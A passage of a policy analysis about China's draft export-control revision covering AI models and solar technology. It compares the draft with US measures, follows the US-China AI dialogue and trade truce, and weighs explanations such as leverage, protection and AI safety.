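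The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Shenzhen meeting six days later brought no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*). That leaves China and the United States to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce in Miami.

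### What has come of the AI talks

The AI talks grew out of the trade talks. Negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since spoken for the US government on both AI and trade.

During the visit, the governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ slightly. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text used the name AI Dialogue and gave the date as "in November 2026".

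The plans were still vague in November. On the 10th, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The same day, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

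The clearest result so far concerns military AI. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is unclear how much further the new agreement goes, because Bessent referred to "any military decisions" at one point and only to major operations at another.

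It is also unclear whether the formal November round took place. On 23 November, the Brookings online event *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) still treated the next steps as an open question.

Export controls are not among the subjects announced for the dialogue, but the talks could still affect them. If the two governments agreed on how to test a model's hacking ability, MOFCOM could use those tests to decide which models need a licence, and would depend less on rankings.

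### How Washington has responded

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting, as AsiaOne reported it, covered military AI, chips and tariffs but not the draft. He said American AI companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He was complaining about the spread of Chinese AI to the rest of the world, which the draft would slow.

The American measure closest in time to the draft was the rule on remote access to chips, which the Commerce Department announced the day after the comment period closed. The department justified the rule by citing the risk that chips would reach China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) places the rule after leaks about Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Neither explanation involves the draft, although the timing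 might suggest retaliation.

China condemned the rule the next day. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused Washington of repeatedly stretching the idea of national security, and Beijing promised to take any necessary countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The complaint is awkward for Beijing because MOFCOM had cited national security a month earlier to justify entries as varied as memory chips and voiceprints.

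### How the United States has controlled AI models

The United States has twice used export controls on AI models themselves, as opposed to the chips they run on. Both attempts ended quickly.

The first was the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Companies from the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan and Britain, could generally have received the weights without a licence if they kept them in those places. Officials would normally have refused applications to export to anyone else. The rule also covered some weights that companies produced abroad on advanced American chips. China's draft has no equivalent provision, so it is unclear whether the draft covers a model that a Beijing company finishes training in Malaysia.

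The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It objected to the burden on American companies and to the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule placed in a second tier.

The second attempt targeted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by name. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic announced the models, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw them. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the curbs on foreign access were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

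| | Diffusion Framework | Anthropic order | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations | Two named models | Models over a threshold for computation, size or rank, or trained on protected data |
| Destinations | Easier for companies from 18 partners | Foreign access in general | No country named |
| Use over a network | Not covered | Covered | Exempt for restricted models |
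| Open weights | Not covered | Not relevant, since both models were closed | Automatic licence for new releases of restricted models |
| Outcome | Abandoned before companies had to comply | Lifted after 19 days | Still a proposal |

The most important difference is in how each side treats use over a network. Anthropic's customers never received the weights of either model, so under MOFCOM's transfer test there would have been no technology export to stop. Washington was worried about what foreign users might do with the models, while the Chinese test mainly prevents foreigners from acquiring the technology.

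The Commerce Department also acted faster and with less warning than MOFCOM. It stopped two products within days, without a published threshold that could have alerted the company, while MOFCOM consulted companies for months and published numbers they could check their models against. The Chinese method is more predictable, but it would be too slow for a model found to be dangerous a week after its release, unless officials used their power to impose a temporary ban.

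### Does the draft target no country?

MOFCOM says the revision "does not target any specific country or region", Global Times reported. According to 玉渊谭天, the United States bases its export controls on how much it trusts each country, while China applies the same objective technical criteria to everyone.

This is a largely fair description of the two texts. Both the Diffusion Framework and the remote-access rule depend on a company's country, while the reported entries in China's draft name no countries. The draft would restrict a model with 2 trillion parameters whether the buyer is in the United States or Kenya.

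The contrast is less sharp than 玉渊谭天 suggests. The Diffusion Framework also had a technical threshold, at the same 10^26 operations, and the Anthropic order affected foreign users in general. 玉渊谭天 also cites, as evidence of American bloc-building, a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive for an alliance of democracies that would control the AI supply chain, but this is one executive's idea and not a rule.

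The draft's criteria determine only whether an exporter needs a licence. Officials, who know the destination, then decide case by case whether to grant one. Under the ministries' 2009 measures on restricted technology, they are to consider national security and whether the export fits China's foreign trade policy. If a company in Hangzhou applied to install the same restricted model at a hospital in Houston and at one in Nairobi, officials could therefore approve one application and refuse the other.

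China can negotiate export controls with individual countries even when the rules apply to all destinations, as it did with its earlier rare-earth controls. In April 2025 it began to require licences for exports of seven rare-earth elements, used in magnets for cars and weapons, whatever the destination. Two months later, the White House said China had agreed to speed up shipments to the United States.

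Chinese law also allows country-specific controls. In December 2024 MOFCOM banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States under the separate dual-use system, though it later suspended the ban. The ministries put nothing similar in the draft, which supports MOFCOM's claim about the text. Outsiders could test its claim about practice only if MOFCOM published approvals and refusals by destination. Discrimination in the American rules is easy to see because they list the countries.

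### Easier terms for one group of countries

One part of the package does depend on the countries involved, because MOFCOM has promised easier terms for exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. China proposed the organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 and presented it partly as a way to help developing countries share the benefits of AI.

If Kenya were a member, for instance, a Chinese developer might find it easier to install a restricted model at a Kenyan public hospital and train staff to run it, because the promise covers capacity building. A sale to a private bank in Nairobi would be harder to describe as capacity building, although the promise also covers "technology sharing", which could mean almost any export. MOFCOM has not specified the terms or said that membership would lift a prohibition.

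Developing countries can already use Chinese AI without these terms, by downloading open weights or paying for API access. The terms would matter for things that a country cannot simply download, such as a closed model installed on government computers, the software for a large computing cluster, or engineers who teach local staff how to train models. Such exports also create longer relationships, because the customer will need updates, repairs and advice.

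The terms suggest that China wants the organisation to offer members practical benefits, and wants influence over AI rules in return. 玉渊谭天 openly hopes that multilateral bodies will gradually recognise or adopt China's approach, which would give the country more say in international technology governance. A government that depends on easier Chinese licences has a reason to support Chinese proposals within the organisation.

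Easier terms for members of China's organisation are in tension with China's criticism of American groupings. When a reporter asked on 16 November about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries, Mao Ning of China's foreign ministry said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles. China could answer that its organisation is open to any country that wants to join. But non-members would still face harder terms, and a country that stays out for political reasons might wait longer for licences.

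### Routine upkeep

MOFCOM describes the draft as one of its regular revisions of the Catalogue to reflect changes in technology. The timing supports this explanation, since work on the draft began in the first half of 2026, according to 玉渊谭天. That was months before Xi's visit to Washington and the American rule on remote access, so neither can have prompted it.

The ministries' procedure for revising the Catalogue is fairly routine, but that does not explain why they chose these 40 technologies. A regular update can also serve other purposes. The 2020 revision, for example, updated an ageing list but also gave Beijing a say over the sale of TikTok. The duty to register at once is also unusual, since the battery draft of January 2025 had no such requirement.

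### Leverage or retaliation

According to a summary by China Money Network, Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator now at the Asia Society, told The National that the draft showed how fragile the truce was and that the United States might soon retaliate with restrictions of its own.

Reuters reporting more directly supports the idea that China is collecting bargaining tools. After the Busan meeting, the White House said China would "effectively eliminate" its rare-earth export controls. *Under cover of trade truce with Trump, China expands economic pressure toolkit* (Chu, 2026) reported in April that Beijing had instead moved quickly to expand its means of economic pressure. A companion article, *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (Chu, 2026), includes controls on critical technology among those means, and the draft fits that pattern.

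China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 are an example of successful leverage. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. Ten days later China announced broad new controls on rare earths, including a similar 50% rule. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese licences even for some goods made outside China, if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. Cui Fan, the trade professor who later defended the 2026 draft, called the controls a reciprocal response and not an escalation, according to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*.

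Three weeks later, in Busan, each side agreed to suspend its new measure, as described in Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade*. China's suspension was to last until November 2026, according to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project. By May 2026 the United States had also eased its controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200.

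| | Rare-earth controls, October 2025 | The draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal system | Dual-use export controls | The Catalogue |
| Published as | Final rules | A proposal with a month for comments |
| Preceded by | A new American rule ten days earlier | Months of work with Chinese companies |
| Reach | Some goods made outside China | Technology leaving China |
| Foreign dependence | High, because China refines most of the world's supply | Low for most AI, higher for solar manufacturing |
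| What followed | Both sides suspended their measures | Not yet decided |

The 2026 draft would put less pressure on the United States than stopping magnet supplies would. A factory that makes electric motors needs new magnets every month, so a stop in supply can halt production within weeks, but a company that already has a design or a model can keep using it. American companies also have stronger AI models of their own and can still download the Chinese models that are already public.

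The solar entries give China more leverage than the AI ones. China could offer to approve exports of equipment for the solar factories that Tesla and SpaceX plan. That offer could have some value to the US government, even though the companies could use slightly less advanced machines instead.

In return, China could also ask the United States not to enforce its chip controls strictly. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would leave the United States with 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027, instead of six times. Rhodium expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from fully committing to strict enforcement, so threats can have some effect even if Beijing never carries them out.

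Retaliation is the less convincing part of this explanation, because the ministries began work on the draft too early to be responding to any American measure of that autumn. They could have been responding to the chip controls of earlier years, but by that standard almost any Chinese technology policy would count as retaliation. Beijing is more likely to use the draft as leverage than to have written it for that purpose. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if this revision takes as long as past ones, the draft will not be final by then. The ministries could delay it or drop an entry as part of a deal without having to repeal any law.

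### Protecting a lead and the companies that hold it

Cui Fan's remark about "cherry-picking" suggests that China also wants to keep foreigners from buying or copying its best technology. 玉渊谭天 similarly writes of stopping sensitive technology transfers disguised as business cooperation.

Much of the draft fits this motive, including the top-ten test, the ban on selling drug platforms and the registration of foreign takeovers. The timing also fits, because the authorities investigated and blocked Meta's purchase of Manus in the same months they began work on the draft.

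The draft offers automatic licences to companies that publish their best models for anyone to download, including competitors. A government would be unlikely to do this if its main aim were to protect its lead in AI. The draft also covers chip design, in which China is behind. Both provisions are somewhat easier to explain if the aim is to keep the companies Chinese. Moonshot can publish Kimi K3's weights and still keep its staff, training methods and next model in China, whereas a foreign buyer of the company would get all of these.

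### A first step in controlling dangerous AI

The draft could be an early safety measure, since MOFCOM says it aims to keep AI under human control. Xi had said during the visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control. Chan noted that the proposal came as the two governments were making progress in their talks on AI safety. The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026) also mentions the draft alongside the new talks and the crisis line. Neither article presents the draft as a product of the talks.

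The ban on AI that generates malicious code fits this reading best. The computation threshold also gives it some support, because American and European rules use similar figures to identify models that may be dangerous.

The draft's exemption for API access is a weakness, because an attacker can do a great deal with a capable model without having its weights. Providers can at least monitor their APIs, but the draft does not require them to. It also makes open releases, which nobody can monitor, easy to license.

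The draft could become useful for AI safety. A licensing office that knows which advanced models are about to leave the country could later ask for safety tests, and the dialogue with Washington could help decide which tests to ask for. There is little sign so far that the ministries have planned this.

### Evidence that could decide between the readings

The four explanations can all be partly true, and different officials may have supported the draft for different reasons. Protection explains more of the 40 entries than the others do. How the ministries finish and apply the rules will be better evidence of their motives than their statements, and the Miami meeting could provide some of that evidence.

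| If this happened | It would support | It would count against |
|---|---|---|
| The ministries finish the revision at their usual pace, whatever happens in the trade talks | Routine upkeep | Leverage |
| China suspends or drops entries in return for lower tariffs or looser chip controls | Leverage | Routine upkeep; control of dangerous AI |
| Officials refuse American buyers but approve similar exports elsewhere | Leverage | Routine upkeep |
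| Officials readily approve foreign purchases of leading AI companies | – | Protection |
| The final rules deny automatic licences to models with strong hacking abilities | Control of dangerous AI | – |
| Such a model gets an automatic licence for open release | – | Control of dangerous AI |
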